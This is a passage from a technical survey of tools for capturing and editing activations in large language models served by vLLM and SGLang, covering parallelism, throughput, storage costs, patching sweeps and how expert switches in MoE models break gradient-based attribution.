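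The documentation covers adding vectors but not replacing activations. A researcher can still build activation patching from these two functions, provided that capture and steering act at the same point of the layer. One request captures the clean activation and another the corrupted one. The patched request repeats the corrupted prompt and adds

v = h_clean − h_corrupted

at the same layer and position, with a scale of 1 and without norm matching. If the corrupted activation is (1, 2) and the clean one is (3, 1), v is (2, −1) and the sum is the clean activation. This works up to rounding for one layer at a time. If the researcher patches two layers in the same run, the first edit changes what arrives at the second layer, and the stored difference no longer produces the clean vector there.

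Flat batches help with patching experiments. To patch each of Llama's 126 layers separately, a researcher can submit 126 copies of the corrupted prompt, each with its own layer and vector, for the engine to process together. Prefix caching must be off, because the copies share a prompt and would otherwise reuse one another's keys and values.

The main uncertainty is how *vLLM-Lens* behaves with CUDA graphs, since it relies on PyTorch hooks and its documentation does not mention graphs. Researchers should check that vLLM is running in eager mode or that the number of captured rows matches the number of prompt and generated tokens.

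### Which ranks to read

The rule of capturing on rank 0 needs a test against the layouts of large MoE models, where attention often runs in several data-parallel groups. For the 12 tokens in the example, four accelerators could give the following results:

| Layout | Ranks with tensor-parallel number 0 | Rows captured there |
|---|---|---|
| TP 4 | 0 | all 12 |
| DP 2, TP 2 | 0 and 2 | 8 (A and B), 4 (C) |
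| DP 4 | 0, 1, 2 and 3 | 5 (A), 3 (B), 4 (C), none |
| TP 4 with sequence parallelism | 0 | 3 of 12 |

The rule works with data parallelism if "rank 0" means the first rank of each tensor-parallel group, as the documentation phrases it. The plugin must then fetch each request's activations from the group that processed it. Code that reads only the first rank of the whole run would lose C in the second layout and both B and C in the third.

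Reading a single rank is not enough under sequence parallelism. DeepSeek's 32-accelerator prefill unit uses sequence parallelism, so a tool would have to read all 32 ranks there. In a pipeline, the plugin also has to read from the stage that holds the layer. For layer 100 of Llama 3.1 405B, that means reading rank 8.

vLLM-Lens's developers claim that it supports all four splitting methods, but the documentation for version 1.1.0 lists only tensor and pipeline parallelism. Anyone using the plugin with data-parallel attention should first run the row count recommended earlier for expert parallelism.

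### Goodfire's pipeline for Kimi K2 Thinking

Goodfire modified SGLang instead, because its engineers expected to need fewer changes there than in vLLM. Their capture point after the feed-forward addition, described earlier, already gave them complete vectors. The remaining problem was to get the vectors off the accelerator without making the forward pass wait, and Goodfire solved it in a series of steps:

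1. During the forward pass, the software copies the activation into a staging buffer on the accelerator. The copy is fast because the data does not leave the accelerator, and the buffer comes from memory that the software reserved in advance.
2. It adds a small record to a ring buffer in CPU memory, a queue that reuses its slots in a circle. The record contains a reference to the staged tensor, information about which tokens it holds, and a CUDA event, a marker that shows when the accelerator has finished the copy.
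3. A separate thread waits for the event and copies the tensor to pinned CPU memory. The operating system cannot move pinned memory, so the accelerator can transfer data there directly while it continues to compute.
4. A writer thread takes the data from pinned memory, restores the original sequences, compresses them and saves them to disk.

The writer has to split the engine's batches back into separate sequences. Suppose sequences A, B and C, with 5, 3 and 4 tokens, pass through in chunks of at most 10 tokens without generating any text. The first captured tensor has ten rows and the second has two. The writer saves rows 0 to 4 of the first tensor as A and rows 5 to 7 as B. It labels rows 8 and 9 as tokens 0 and 1 of C, and the two rows of the second tensor as tokens 2 and 3, so that later programs can join them. Every piece carries a sequence identifier, a token offset and a chunk index.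 Without these labels, the vectors could still be used to train a sparse autoencoder, but nobody could look up the text that activates one of its features.

Goodfire skipped capture during decode because it could generate the texts beforehand and then run them through the model as prompts. In exact arithmetic, this gives the same activations as capturing them during generation, since each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. But prefill and decode round differently, and in an MoE model a small difference can change which experts run. This hardly matters for a sparse autoencoder that learns from billions of tokens, but it matters more if a researcher wants to explain why the model chose a particular word in a single run.

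Goodfire also left out support for CUDA graphs, which would have brought little benefit without decode. The capture path therefore doesn't show how to read or edit a model's activations while it generates. Goodfire has steered Kimi K2 Thinking mid-reasoning with software built on this pipeline, but has not described how the steering works.

### vLLM's own extraction

vLLM has had a built-in way to save activations since version 0.18.0. It grew out of speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together. Some draft models, such as Eagle-3, take the large model's activations as input, so vLLM already had code to deliver them. Schmitt-Ulms describes a dummy draft model that receives these activations and, instead of predicting anything, writes them into a key-value cache of its own. A connector, the component that vLLM uses to move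 cache data elsewhere, then saves them to disk.

This approach lets vLLM manage the activations like any other cache entries. vLLM reserves memory for them, tracks chunks and can reuse the activations of a cached prefix, which avoids the missing rows described above. Each request produces a file containing the token IDs and a tensor with dimensions of prompt length, number of chosen layers and hidden size.

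However, caching activations uses memory. Activations from four layers of DeepSeek-V3 take 4 × 7,168 × 2 bytes, or about 57 KB per token, compared with about 70 KB per token for the model's KV cache. For Llama 3.1 405B, the figures are 131 KB and 516 KB. These figures exclude any duplication across ranks. IBM's *vLLM.hook* also lists the loss of KV cache space as a drawback.

The feature saves activations for prompt tokens only. To study a generated answer, the researcher must append it to the prompt and resubmit the full text, as in Goodfire's method. Schmitt-Ulms confirms that extraction works with tensor and data parallelism on a single node, so the documented use does not include the 16-bit version of Llama 3.1 405B, which needs two H100 nodes. The initial connector also blocked the engine while it wrote to disk.

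According to vLLM, activations from the last layer come without the final normalisation. To use the logit lens, the researcher has to apply it before multiplying by the output matrix, or the predicted words will be wrong.

### Capture inside the graph

Three other tools place capture or steering inside the recorded graph. The first version of IBM's vLLM Hook shows why this is worth the effort. Every hook made the model wait while it copied data to the CPU, and prevented the engine from replaying its graphs. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found this version unusably slow even at one request per second.

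That result no longer describes the current software, because the redesign in *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the graphs by default. The plugin reserves a fixed buffer for each layer before recording the graph, and the graph writes to these buffers on every replay. Between passes, the plugin sorts the contents by request. PyTorch hooks remain available for eager mode. The new version requires Model Runner V2, vLLM's rewritten code for preparing inputs and executing the model.

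The plugin has one worker that captures hidden states, one that captures queries and keys, and one that steers. A configuration file lists the layers or heads of interest. Fast attention kernels process the keys in blocks and keep only the running result, so no hook can read the attention weights afterwards. Ko and colleagues therefore save the queries and keys and recompute the weights for a few chosen heads.

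Yu and colleagues built DMI, a tool that captures activations but does not edit them. Its basic component, a HookPoint, is a custom operation in the model's code that copies a tensor into an accelerator buffer and passes the original on unchanged. Because it is an ordinary accelerator operation, the graph records and replays it like the rest of the model. A CPU thread empties the buffer and attaches request and token labels, which DMI prepares before each pass. DMI can capture the residual stream, queries, keys, values, head outputs, feed-forward activations and logits, in both prefill and decode. According to ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, DMI makes roughly 438 captures per pass on the small model Qwen3-4B, while vLLM's own extraction produces 37 hidden-state tensors per request.

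Captured activations can arrive faster than the link to CPU memory can carry them, and any buffer then eventually fills up. Goodfire's description does not cover this case. DMI lets the researcher choose between pausing the model until there is room and dropping some requests from capture. Pausing is safer for a dataset that should cover every prompt. The option that drops the most recently added requests could also bias a sample, for example by leaving out more text from busy periods.

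Unlike systems that follow the rank-0 rule, DMI has every rank capture what it holds and label each record with the rank's position in the parallel layout. The researcher joins the records later. This avoids communication during the run and preserves heads and neurons that rank 0 does not have. But the labels identify only the rank, so the researcher still has to know whether to concatenate the records, sum them or discard duplicates.

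Capture can also change what it measures. A compiler often merges neighbouring operations, and a HookPoint between them forces the intermediate value into memory, where it is rounded to 16 bits. On Qwen3-0.6B, a dense model, most HookPoints left the output identical bit for bit, but those on queries and keys altered it slightly. The difference disappeared in 32-bit arithmetic. In an MoE model, a change that small could move one expert's score past another's, so researchers should compare the selected experts with capture on and off.

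*OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) offers the widest choice of edits. It surveys 20 interpretability methods and presents a system built on vLLM that supports the reads and writes those methods use. The researcher specifies a location, the layers, an operation and, if needed, a condition. In one example, the software compares the activation at layer 12 with a chosen vector, and only if they are similar enough does it add a refusal vector at several later layers. Desai and colleagues had described multi-layer steering during generation as missing from inference engines, and OrigaMI supports it inside the recorded graph. For each request, a row of bits in a fixed buffer determines which interventions apply, much like the mask m above.

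OrigaMI can also export attention weights directly, through a modified attention kernel that keeps only those above a threshold, which avoids storing a weight for every pair of tokens. The weights for one token and head sum to one, so at most ten of them can exceed 0.1, however long the text is. The system cannot yet apply different interventions to requests that share a cached prefix. This limits controlled comparisons, because a steered run and its unsteered control usually have the same prompt.

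### What the tools offer

| Tool | Reads | Writes | Documented parallelism | Phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *vLLM-Lens* 1.1.0 | residual stream | residual stream, by adding vectors | tensor and pipeline, across nodes | both |
| Goodfire's SGLang fork | residual stream | steering, method not described | tensor, one node | capture in prefill only |
| vLLM's extraction | hidden states of chosen layers | nothing | tensor and data, one node | prompt tokens only |
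| vLLM Hook v1 | hidden states, queries, keys | hidden states | tensor, mentioned in sample code | steering during generation; capture examples mostly on prompts |
| DMI | residual stream, attention and feed-forward values, logits | nothing | tensor, pipeline and expert; tested with tensor | both |
| OrigaMI | block inputs and outputs, attention values, router scores | block outputs, attention values, router scores | tensor | both |

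The parallelism column deserves the most caution. Yu and colleagues explain how DMI would work with expert parallelism, but tested it only on dense models with at most four accelerators. The largest test by Blum and colleagues used a dense model with 123 billion parameters on eight accelerators. Among the tools in the table, only *vLLM-Lens* has documentation for use across several nodes. A tool that supports CUDA graphs may still not support a split model. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026) describes a capture system for vLLM 0.19 that supports graphs but will not start if the engine uses tensor, pipeline or data parallelism. That is at least safer than returning one rank's slice as if it were the whole activation.

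None of the tools documents access to the output of a single expert. OrigaMI reads and changes the router's scores before the experts run, and vLLM has a field for returning the selected experts, but neither gives an expert's output. DMI can place a HookPoint anywhere in the model's PyTorch code, but fused expert kernels leave no separate tensor to copy. Even where such a tensor exists, DMI prepares its token labels before the pass, and therefore before the router assigns tokens to experts. A tool for capturing expert outputs would have to take the labels from the dispatch step instead. Until such a tool exists, researchers have to recompute expert outputs separately, as described earlier.

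Edits to single heads are rare. vLLM Hook and DMI can read the queries and keys of individual heads, but vLLM Hook steers only whole hidden states and DMI makes no edits. OrigaMI can write to the head outputs just before the output matrix. Blum and colleagues do not describe how a kernel finds the rank that holds a given head, so the earlier advice to test heads on more than one rank also applies here.

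No tool in the table documents a backward pass, so attribution patching and training through the model still require the frameworks in the previous section. An engine can do direct patching, which needs only forward passes. Patching each of the 16,128 attention heads in Llama 3.1 405B is a large job even in full batches, but patching the residual stream at one token position takes 126 patched requests per pair of prompts, few enough to make the gradient approximation unnecessary.

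## Measurements of speed, storage and network traffic

Nearly all published speed figures for capture tools come from the tools' own developers, who also chose the hardware and the baselines. The reported speedups range from 1.6 to 45 times, and the choice of baseline explains much of that range. A researcher planning an experiment also needs to know how many bytes of activation data each token produces and how much data the network must carry, both of which can be calculated from the model's dimensions.

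### Speed comparisons

The UK AI Security Institute timed its plugin vLLM-Lens and other tools on OPT-30B, an older dense model from Meta. Each tool generated 1,000 completions for prompts from the Alpaca instruction dataset and saved one layer's residual stream for every token.

| Compared with | Speed of vLLM-Lens |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face Transformers with hooks | 8.1 times faster |
| NNsight's vLLM version, release 0.6.3 | 10.6 times faster |
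| TransformerLens, a library for research on model internals | 44.8 times faster |
| vLLM without capture | about 20% slower |

The last row comes closest to measuring the overhead of capture itself. The comparisons with Transformers and TransformerLens mostly reflect the speed of vLLM, since the developers estimate that Transformers is already about ten times slower than vLLM. They caution that they optimised vLLM-Lens on the same cluster that ran the benchmark and did not test NNsight's remote execution. They also note that, for libraries that need a manual batch size, they started at 512 and halved it until the run fitted in memory, so a finer search might have made those libraries somewhat faster.

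The NNsight figure is out of date. The developers attribute most of the gap to problems that a later change to NNsight addresses. In a provisional test with that change, NNsight matched vLLM-Lens's speed on one accelerator and was 1.9 times slower on four with tensor parallelism.

A second benchmark applied three lie-detection probes to 371 samples from a role-playing dataset. Each node had four H100 accelerators. The larger models used tensor parallelism within nodes and pipeline parallelism between them.

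| Model | Nodes | Accelerators | Time (min:s) | Accelerator-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 2 | 1:58 | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1 | 4 | 1:56 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 16 | 3:22 | 54 |
| GLM-5 (8-bit) | 5 | 20 | 5:43 | 114 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4 | 16 | 4:26 | 71 |

The elapsed times are short enough for everyday research, even on a model with a trillion parameters. However, the DeepSeek run used about seven times as much accelerator time as the gpt-oss run, as shown in the last column, which is the product of the two before it. The benchmark has no run without capture, so it can't be used to measure how much overhead capture adds across nodes. It also has no comparison with another tool, because NNsight's vLLM version ran out of memory on several nodes, even with small models. The developers list only tensor and pipeline sizes, so readers can infer little from the times about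 the all-to-all exchanges of expert parallelism.

Desai and colleagues claim a speedup of up to 41 times for their logit-lens tool. On Llama 3.1 8B, it generated and analysed 500 tokens in 20 seconds, while their own version of an earlier tool, LogitLens4LLMs, took 833 seconds. The earlier tool reruns the model for each layer, and Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so avoiding those reruns could account for most of the speedup. The paper's text describes a baseline on one accelerator, while its results table describes one on four, but the reruns could explain most of the difference in either case.

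The paper's other speed figures are no more reliable. The abstract gives a range of 20 to 100 tokens per second, but the five models average between 17.0 and 28.5 in a table whose caption still contains a note about replacing dummy values. A 1,500-token run on the 70B model takes 75 seconds according to the text but 61.3 according to a table. No table supports the claim of up to seven times less activation memory, and none gives the speed of the same models with capture turned off.

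Tools that capture activations inside the engine's recorded graph have much lower reported overhead. Yu and colleagues report that DMI slows offline batches by 0.4% to 6.8% and moderate online serving by about 6%. *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction*, published by the same project, ProjectDMX, compares DMI with vLLM's built-in extraction on the small model Qwen3-4B. At a batch size of 32, DMI processed 23,995 prompt tokens per second and the built-in extraction 14,833. ProjectDMX also reports that DMI stored about 13 times as much data per token.

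The comparison gives DMI's overhead as 15.4 times lower than that of the built-in extraction. If overhead means extra time per token, the three numbers imply a speed of about 25,100 tokens per second without capture. DMI would then have added 4.5% to the time per token, and the built-in extraction 69%. The first version of the built-in extraction used a blocking write to disk, which could explain much of the difference.

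Saving less data also reduces overhead. IBM reports that its plugin's delay does not grow with prompt length when the plugin saves activations only at the last position.

### Bytes per token

The table below gives the data that one token produces, at 2 bytes per number except in the last row.

| What the researcher saves | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, one layer | 33 kB | 14 kB |
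| Residual stream, all layers | 4.1 MB | 0.87 MB |
| Feed-forward neurons, all layers | 13.4 MB | 2.2 MB |
| Output of each expert that ran | none | 7.5 MB |
| Router scores | none | 30 kB |
| Numbers of the selected experts, 1 byte each | none | 464 bytes |

For the residual stream, the calculation is layers × width × bytes:

Llama 3.1 405B: 126 × 16,384 × 2 = 4,128,768 bytes

DeepSeek-V3: 61 × 7,168 × 2 = 874,496 bytes

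Llama has fewer parameters than DeepSeek-V3 but produces almost five times as much residual data, because it is wider and has twice as many layers. The amount of residual data depends on width and layer count, not on the number of experts in each layer. Storing the experts' outputs separately takes more than eight times as much space as storing the residual stream, because each MoE layer produces nine vectors per token, including the shared expert's.

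Activation data grows more slowly than computation as models get larger. Llama 3.1 8B produces 0.26 MB of residual stream data per token across all its layers, and the 405B model produces 16 times as much with about 50 times the computation. Saving the residual stream should therefore slow the larger model by a smaller percentage, if the software copies the data while the model continues to run.

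The index numbers of the selected experts take far less storage than any other record of what an MoE model did. DeepSeek-V3 selects 8 experts in each of 58 layers, so one token has 464 entries. Each entry fits in one byte, which can hold 256 different values, because the model has 256 experts per layer. A model with 384 experts per layer, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, needs two bytes per entry.

Software may use more. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a system for reinforcement learning that records the experts selected while a model generates text and forces the same selection during training. It stores each choice as a 32-bit integer, and the size in bytes is

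4 × (tokens − 1) × layers × k

For 32,768 tokens, 60 layers and k = 8, this gives 63 MB, close to RadixArk's figure of roughly 60 MB. DeepSeek-V3 would need 61 MB for the same text, or 15 MB with one byte per entry. Its residual stream would take 28.7 GB. RadixArk still considers the expert numbers a burden to carry, since a training run has to keep them in memory for many long texts at once.

The largest capture run with published figures is Goodfire's collection from Kimi K2 Thinking, which saved one layer for 3 billion tokens. The node with eight accelerators processed 14,000 tokens per second while capturing. Two calculations confirm that the published numbers fit together. At that speed, one node needs 3,000,000,000 / 14,000 = 214,000 seconds, or 59.5 hours, so ten nodes need about six hours, as Goodfire says. Kimi K2 Thinking has the same residual width as DeepSeek-V3, so the uncompressed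 data take

3,000,000,000 × 7,168 × 2 bytes = 43 TB

Goodfire stored about 33 TB after compression, a saving of 23%.

Goodfire also estimates that a simpler approach on the same ten nodes would have taken close to a week. By that estimate, the pipeline is roughly 28 times faster, which is a more realistic measure of the gain than the comparison with 100 tokens per second.

Capturing only one layer kept the data rate low. Each node processed 14,000 tokens per second and produced 14,336 bytes per token, or 0.2 GB per second before compression. Capturing all 61 layers would produce 12 GB per second per node and 2.6 petabytes in total for the 3 billion tokens, which few research groups could store. The expert numbers for the same tokens would take a few terabytes.

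A tool that reads the residual stream from a single tensor-parallel rank sends all the data through one accelerator's link to CPU memory. For Llama, saving the residual stream at the first machine's 63 layers produces 2.1 MB per token. Since the eight ranks hold identical copies, they could split the layers between them, with rank 0 saving layers 0, 8, 16 and so on, and rank 1 saving layers 1, 9, 17 and so on. Each link would then carry an eighth of the data.

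### What the model itself sends

A hook competes with communication that the model needs anyway. In the common ring form of an all-reduce, each of n ranks sends 2(n − 1)/n times the size of the vector. For Llama at TP 8, that is

2 × 7/8 × 32,768 = 57,344 bytes per token

Each machine performs 126 all-reduces for its 63 layers, so every accelerator sends 7.2 MB per token. The pipeline sends the residual stream between the two machines only once per token, which takes 33 kB. If Llama instead used tensor parallelism across all 16 accelerators, each machine would have to send the other at least one full vector in each of the 252 all-reduces. This would total at least 8.3 MB per token, 252 times the pipeline's traffic between machines.

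The all-to-all traffic of DeepSeek-V3 falls between these two figures. In the four-node prefill unit, a token can reach at most three other nodes. Each copy sent out takes 7,168 bytes in the 8-bit format, and each returning sum takes 14,336 bytes, so the limit is

58 × 3 × (7,168 + 14,336) = 3.7 MB per token

The time this takes depends on the hardware. In *UCCL-EP*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) list the connections of the cloud machines they rented. In an H100 node, NVLink, NVIDIA's link between accelerators, provides 900 GB per second per accelerator, counting both directions. Eight InfiniBand network cards, each running at 400 gigabits per second, connect the node to the network at a total of 400 GB per second, or 50 GB per second per accelerator.

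*X-MoE* (Yuan, Dash and colleagues, 2025) describes less even link speeds on Frontier, a supercomputer built from AMD accelerators. Each node has four MI250X modules with two chips each, and software treats the eight chips as separate accelerators. The two chips in a module exchange up to 200 GB per second, while chips in different modules exchange 50 to 100 GB per second. Each node also has four network cards for HPE's Slingshot network. Each card carries 25 GB per second, which gives the node 100 GB per second in total, or 12.5 GB per second per accelerator.

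The next table gives the shortest possible transfer times for 4,096 tokens that start on one node.

| Arrangement | Network data | InfiniBand, 400 GB/s | Slingshot on Frontier, 100 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, pipeline between two machines | 0.13 GB | 0.3 ms | 1.3 ms |
| Llama, TP 16 across two machines | 34 GB | 85 ms | 338 ms |
| DeepSeek-V3, expert parallelism on four nodes | up to 15 GB | 38 ms | 153 ms |

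Real transfers take longer because the calculation assumes full use of every network card and no waiting, but the ratios are still informative. A dense model spends little time on transfers over a slow network if a pipeline divides the model there. With expert parallelism between nodes, the MoE model spends time on network transfers in every MoE layer, even though each token uses only 37 billion parameters.

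If a hook gathers all of a layer's feed-forward neurons on every Llama rank for 4,096 tokens, each rank receives another 382 MB, as calculated earlier. Each rank already sends 470 MB for the layer's two all-reduces, so gathering the neurons in every layer would nearly double the communication within each machine. Over NVLink, the extra data takes just under a millisecond per layer.

During decode, each exchange moves very little data, so its fixed delay matters more than its size. If one exchange takes 20 microseconds, a hook that adds one in each of Llama's 126 layers delays every generated token by about 2.5 milliseconds.

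### Expert communication on other networks

Yuan and colleagues measured expert parallelism during training on Frontier, but a forward pass sends tokens to experts in the same way at inference. Standard software sends a separate copy of a token's vector to each selected expert, even when several of those experts are on the same node. In a test with 256 experts on 32 accelerators in four nodes, with eight experts selected per token, 54.8% of the copies were redundant.

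Random routing would produce that figure. With four nodes, the chance that a given node has none of a token's eight experts is 0.096, so the token reaches 4 × 0.904 = 3.61 nodes on average, and the redundant share is 1 − 3.61/8 = 54.8%. The same calculation for two nodes gives 75.1%, the highest rate in the paper. A steered or specialised model may route tokens less evenly, which would change the redundant share.

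X-MoE sends one copy of a token to each node and duplicates it there over the faster local links, much as DeepSeek's software does. This shortened the transfers between nodes by 52.5%, close to the redundant share, and made dispatch 1.55 times faster overall. A hook that fetches every expert's output separately over the network would lose part of this gain. Returning eight outputs of 14,336 bytes each instead of three sums would raise the return traffic per layer from 43 to 115 kB. Saving the outputs on the accelerators that compute them, with token labels, and joining the files later uses less network bandwidth.

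Some of the saved rows may also be empty. Several of the older systems that Yuan and colleagues tested reserve a fixed number of places per expert and fill unused places with zeros. If each expert has room for 1.25 times the average load, at least a fifth of the places hold zeros. A hook on such a buffer would save the zeros as if they were activations.

Frontier's network became much less predictable beyond 256 accelerators, where Yuan and colleagues saw some all-to-all exchanges take more than ten times as long as the average. They suspect that traffic between racks and congestion from other users' jobs caused the delays. A research run on DeepSeek-V3 needs far fewer accelerators, but it can still share the network with other jobs. Alternating runs with and without a hook therefore gives a more reliable measure of how much the hook slows the model, because other jobs' traffic may be responsible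 for a single slow run.

The communication software may not run on a given machine. DeepSeek's library for expert parallelism, DeepEP, lets the accelerator instruct the network card directly. This suits MoE layers because their messages are small. To fill a 400-gigabit connection with 7 kB vectors, an accelerator has to send about 7 million per second. But the official version supports only NVIDIA accelerators with NVIDIA network cards, so it does not run on Amazon's cloud network, for example.

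Mao and colleagues' UCCL-EP instead has the accelerator pass 16-byte commands to CPU threads, which then start the transfers. The vectors still travel directly between accelerator memory and the network. On InfiniBand, UCCL-EP's dispatch time was within 5% of DeepEP's in the large-batch mode and slightly slower for the small batches of decode. Mao and colleagues also tested it on Amazon's network and on Broadcom cards, but not on Slingshot.

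DeepSeek-R1, which has DeepSeek-V3's architecture, processed 46,000 prompt tokens per second in SGLang on 16 H200 accelerators, with prompts of 4,096 tokens and answers of five. This was about 5% more than with NVIDIA's general communication library. On 32 accelerators it processed 74,000 tokens per second, about 20% fewer per accelerator than on 16. Saving the residual stream at all layers at 74,000 tokens per second would produce 65 GB per second, or 233 TB per hour.

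The main consequence for hooks is that different machines use different software to produce the dispatch indices, which link each expert's rows to tokens. UCCL-EP keeps DeepEP's programming interface, so code that reads the indices through that interface has a good chance of working with both. It would need changes for a library with a different interface. UCCL-EP also uses four CPU threads per accelerator and raised average CPU use from 8% to 22%. Capture tools need CPU threads too, but these 192-core machines would still have plenty of spare capacity.

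### The cost of a patching sweep

Activation patching requires little storage but a lot of computation. Suppose a researcher patches the residual stream of Llama 3.1 405B at every layer and every position of a 50-token prompt. The clean activations take 50 × 4.1 MB = 206 MB, and each patched run returns one logit difference. But the sweep needs 126 × 50 = 6,300 runs for each pair of prompts, which means processing 315,000 tokens. Patching each of the 16,128 attention heads, at all positions together, means processing 806,400 tokens.

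The speed of these runs can be roughly estimated from the DeepSeek-R1 result of 46,000 tokens per second on 16 accelerators. Llama uses 405 billion parameters per token instead of 37 billion, so it needs about 11 times the computation. It also runs in 16 bits here instead of 8, and RadixArk notes that accelerators roughly double their peak speed each time the precision halves. At the same efficiency, Llama would process about 46,000 / 11 / 2 = 2,100 tokens per second.

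| Sweep over one pair of 50-token prompts | Runs | Time on 16 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, residual stream at each layer and position | 6,300 | 2.5 minutes |
| Llama, each attention head | 16,128 | 6.4 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V3, residual stream at each layer and position | 3,050 | 3 seconds |
| DeepSeek-V3, each selected expert at each position | 23,200 | 25 seconds |

The times assume full batches and hooks that add no delay. With the 20% loss of speed measured for vLLM-Lens, the first sweep would take about three minutes. The last row assumes that the engine can set individual gate weights to zero for each request without slowing down, which no published benchmark has tested.

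A study normally averages over many pairs, and for 100 pairs the two Llama sweeps would take about 4 and 11 hours. At 100 tokens per second, Goodfire's example of naive throughput, the 4-hour sweep would take three and a half days. Fast engines therefore make direct patching practical for short prompts.

Two shortcuts could reduce the work further. A patch at position 30 cannot affect positions 1 to 29, so the engine could reuse their keys and values from the unpatched run. A patch at layer 80 likewise leaves earlier layers unchanged, so the run could start at layer 80 from a saved residual stream. Each shortcut saves about half of the computation on average, and together they save about three quarters. The engine would have to keep the unpatched cache separate from the patched ones and be able to start a run partway through the layers.

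A complete sweep is still impractical for long prompts. Doubling the prompt's length doubles the number of runs and at least doubles the computation in each, so the sweep takes at least four times as much computation. With 4,096 tokens, patching every layer and position takes 516,096 runs and 2.1 billion tokens, or more than 11 days for one pair at the estimated speed. The researcher would have to patch groups of neighbouring tokens together, test only selected positions, or use gradients to find the promising ones first.

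## Controlled experiments on interventions when expert selection can change

An edit to an MoE model can be applied correctly on every rank and still be hard to interpret, because it may change which experts run in later layers. Suppose a router scores four experts 2.00, 1.50, 1.45 and 0.20 for a token and runs the top two. An edit in an earlier layer changes the middle two scores to 1.47 and 1.49, so the third expert replaces the second. At full weight, the first three experts would change the final logit difference by 1.0, 2.0 and −1.0. These numbers are invented, and the example ignores the edit's effect on the experts' input.

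| Rule | Experts that run | Weights | Contribution to the logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 1 and 2 | 0.622, 0.378 | 1.378 |
| Edit, natural routing | 1 and 3 | 0.625, 0.375 | 0.250 |
| Edit, fixed experts, free weights | 1 and 2 | 0.629, 0.371 | 1.371 |
| Edit, experts and weights fixed | 1 and 2 | 0.622, 0.378 | 1.378 |

In code, the three rules differ by a few lines:

```python
z = router(u)                        # scores for one token
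chosen = z.topk(2).indices if mode == "natural" else saved_experts
g = torch.softmax(z[chosen], dim=-1)
if mode == "all_fixed":
    g = saved_weights
```

`saved_experts` and `saved_weights` come from the unedited run. Claims that an edit steers a model should be based on results with natural routing, which show how the edit affects the model as it normally works. Fixing the experts but not their weights prevents all switches between experts but keeps every gradual response, including changes in the weights. If the weights are fixed too, the edit can act only through attention and through how the same experts respond to a changed input.

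The last two rules can put the model in a state it would never reach on its own, for example by running an expert whose score has dropped sharply. Papers call both rules "fixed routing", so readers have to check which one a result refers to.

### Why gradients miss a switch

Attribution patching multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient of the measurement, so it assumes that the measurement changes at a constant rate between the old activation and the new one. Let t run from 0 (no edit) to 1 (the full edit). In the example, the second expert's score is 1.50 − 0.03t and the third's is 1.45 + 0.04t. The gradient at t = 0 reflects only the second expert's slight loss of weight, so the predicted effect is −0.007, while the actual effect is −1.128. The scores meet at t = 0.71, where the third expert replaces the second and the contribution drops from 1.373 to 0.255.

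A natural remedy is to compute gradients at several points along the way. With f(t) as the measurement, f′ and f″ as its first and second derivatives, and K steps, the estimate is

Σ_j [ f′(j/K)/K + f″(j/K)/(2K²) ], for j from 0 to K − 1

With five steps, the last point is at t = 0.8, past the switch, where the third expert is already running. The estimate is still only −0.009, and it approaches −0.010 as K grows, because each derivative measures the slope on one side of the switch and none measures the size of the drop. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* that, for any path with finitely many switches, the total change is the sum of the gradual changes and the jumps, and adding steps recovers only the gradual changes. Here the total is −0.010 − 1.118 = −1.128.

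A switch between experts may have little effect on the model's output, because the two experts may return similar vectors or later layers may cancel the difference. The size of the error in real models therefore has to be measured.

### Replacing experts in two models

Xu and colleagues measured the effect of changing which experts are selected in Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B. In each layer, both models route each token to eight experts, chosen from 256 in the Qwen model and 128 in the Gemma model. At the last token of a prompt, in up to three chosen layers, they replaced one selected expert with a high-scoring expert that had not been selected. They then measured the score of the correct answer minus the score of the answer that had been its strongest rival in the unedited run.

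The experiment covered 32 combinations of two or three replacements on each of 24 multiple-choice questions. Each combination ran once with natural routing in the other layers and once with the experts in those layers fixed but their weights free to change. The table compares the measured effects with the five-step gradient estimate. The last row gives the share of the five largest measured effects per question that were also in the estimate's top five.

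| | Qwen3.6, natural | Qwen3.6, fixed experts | Gemma4, natural | Gemma4, fixed experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of the effect | 0.108 | 0.098 | 0.401 | 0.372 |
| Average error of the estimate | 0.0553 | 0.000249 | 0.1215 | 0.001385 |
| Largest effects found | 63.3% | 100% | 78.3% | 98.3% |

Holding the experts fixed made the estimate 222 times more accurate on Qwen3.6 and 88 times more accurate on Gemma4, and the error fell on every question. Under natural routing, increasing the number of steps from five to twenty hardly helped. On a subset of eight combinations per question, the error went from 0.05692 to 0.05691 on Qwen3.6 and from 0.11515 to 0.11344 on Gemma4. These results are strong evidence that the gradients fail because of expert switches rather than ordinary curvature.

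Fixing the later experts changed individual effects much more than it changed their average size. The edits kept 91.2% and 92.8% of their average size. But for the same combination, the effects with fixed and natural expert selection differed by an average of 0.058 on Qwen3.6, more than half the average natural effect, and by 0.123 on Gemma4, or 31% of that model's average. The averages stay close because switches enlarge some effects and shrink others. A researcher who fixes the experts to make gradients work will therefore get accurate predictions of the fixed-expert effect, which differs somewhat from the natural one.

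The set of selected experts changed in at least one later layer in 91.5% of the natural runs on Qwen3.6 and 83.5% on Gemma4. On average, it changed in 3.2 layers on Qwen3.6 and 2.3 on Gemma4, out of at most ten layers after the first edited one where expert selection could change.

### The cost of predicting switches

Xu and colleagues then built a predictor for the missing part. From one unedited run, it records the router scores and the outputs of the candidate experts, including those that were not selected. It also stores derivatives that link each expert's output to the scores of later routers and to the final measurement. For a given replacement, a simplified model works through the routers in order. It estimates how the replacement shifts a router's scores, applies the real top-k rule to the shifted scores, and carries the consequences on to the next router. It does so once with free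 choices and once with fixed ones:

prediction = one-step estimate + S_natural − S_fixed

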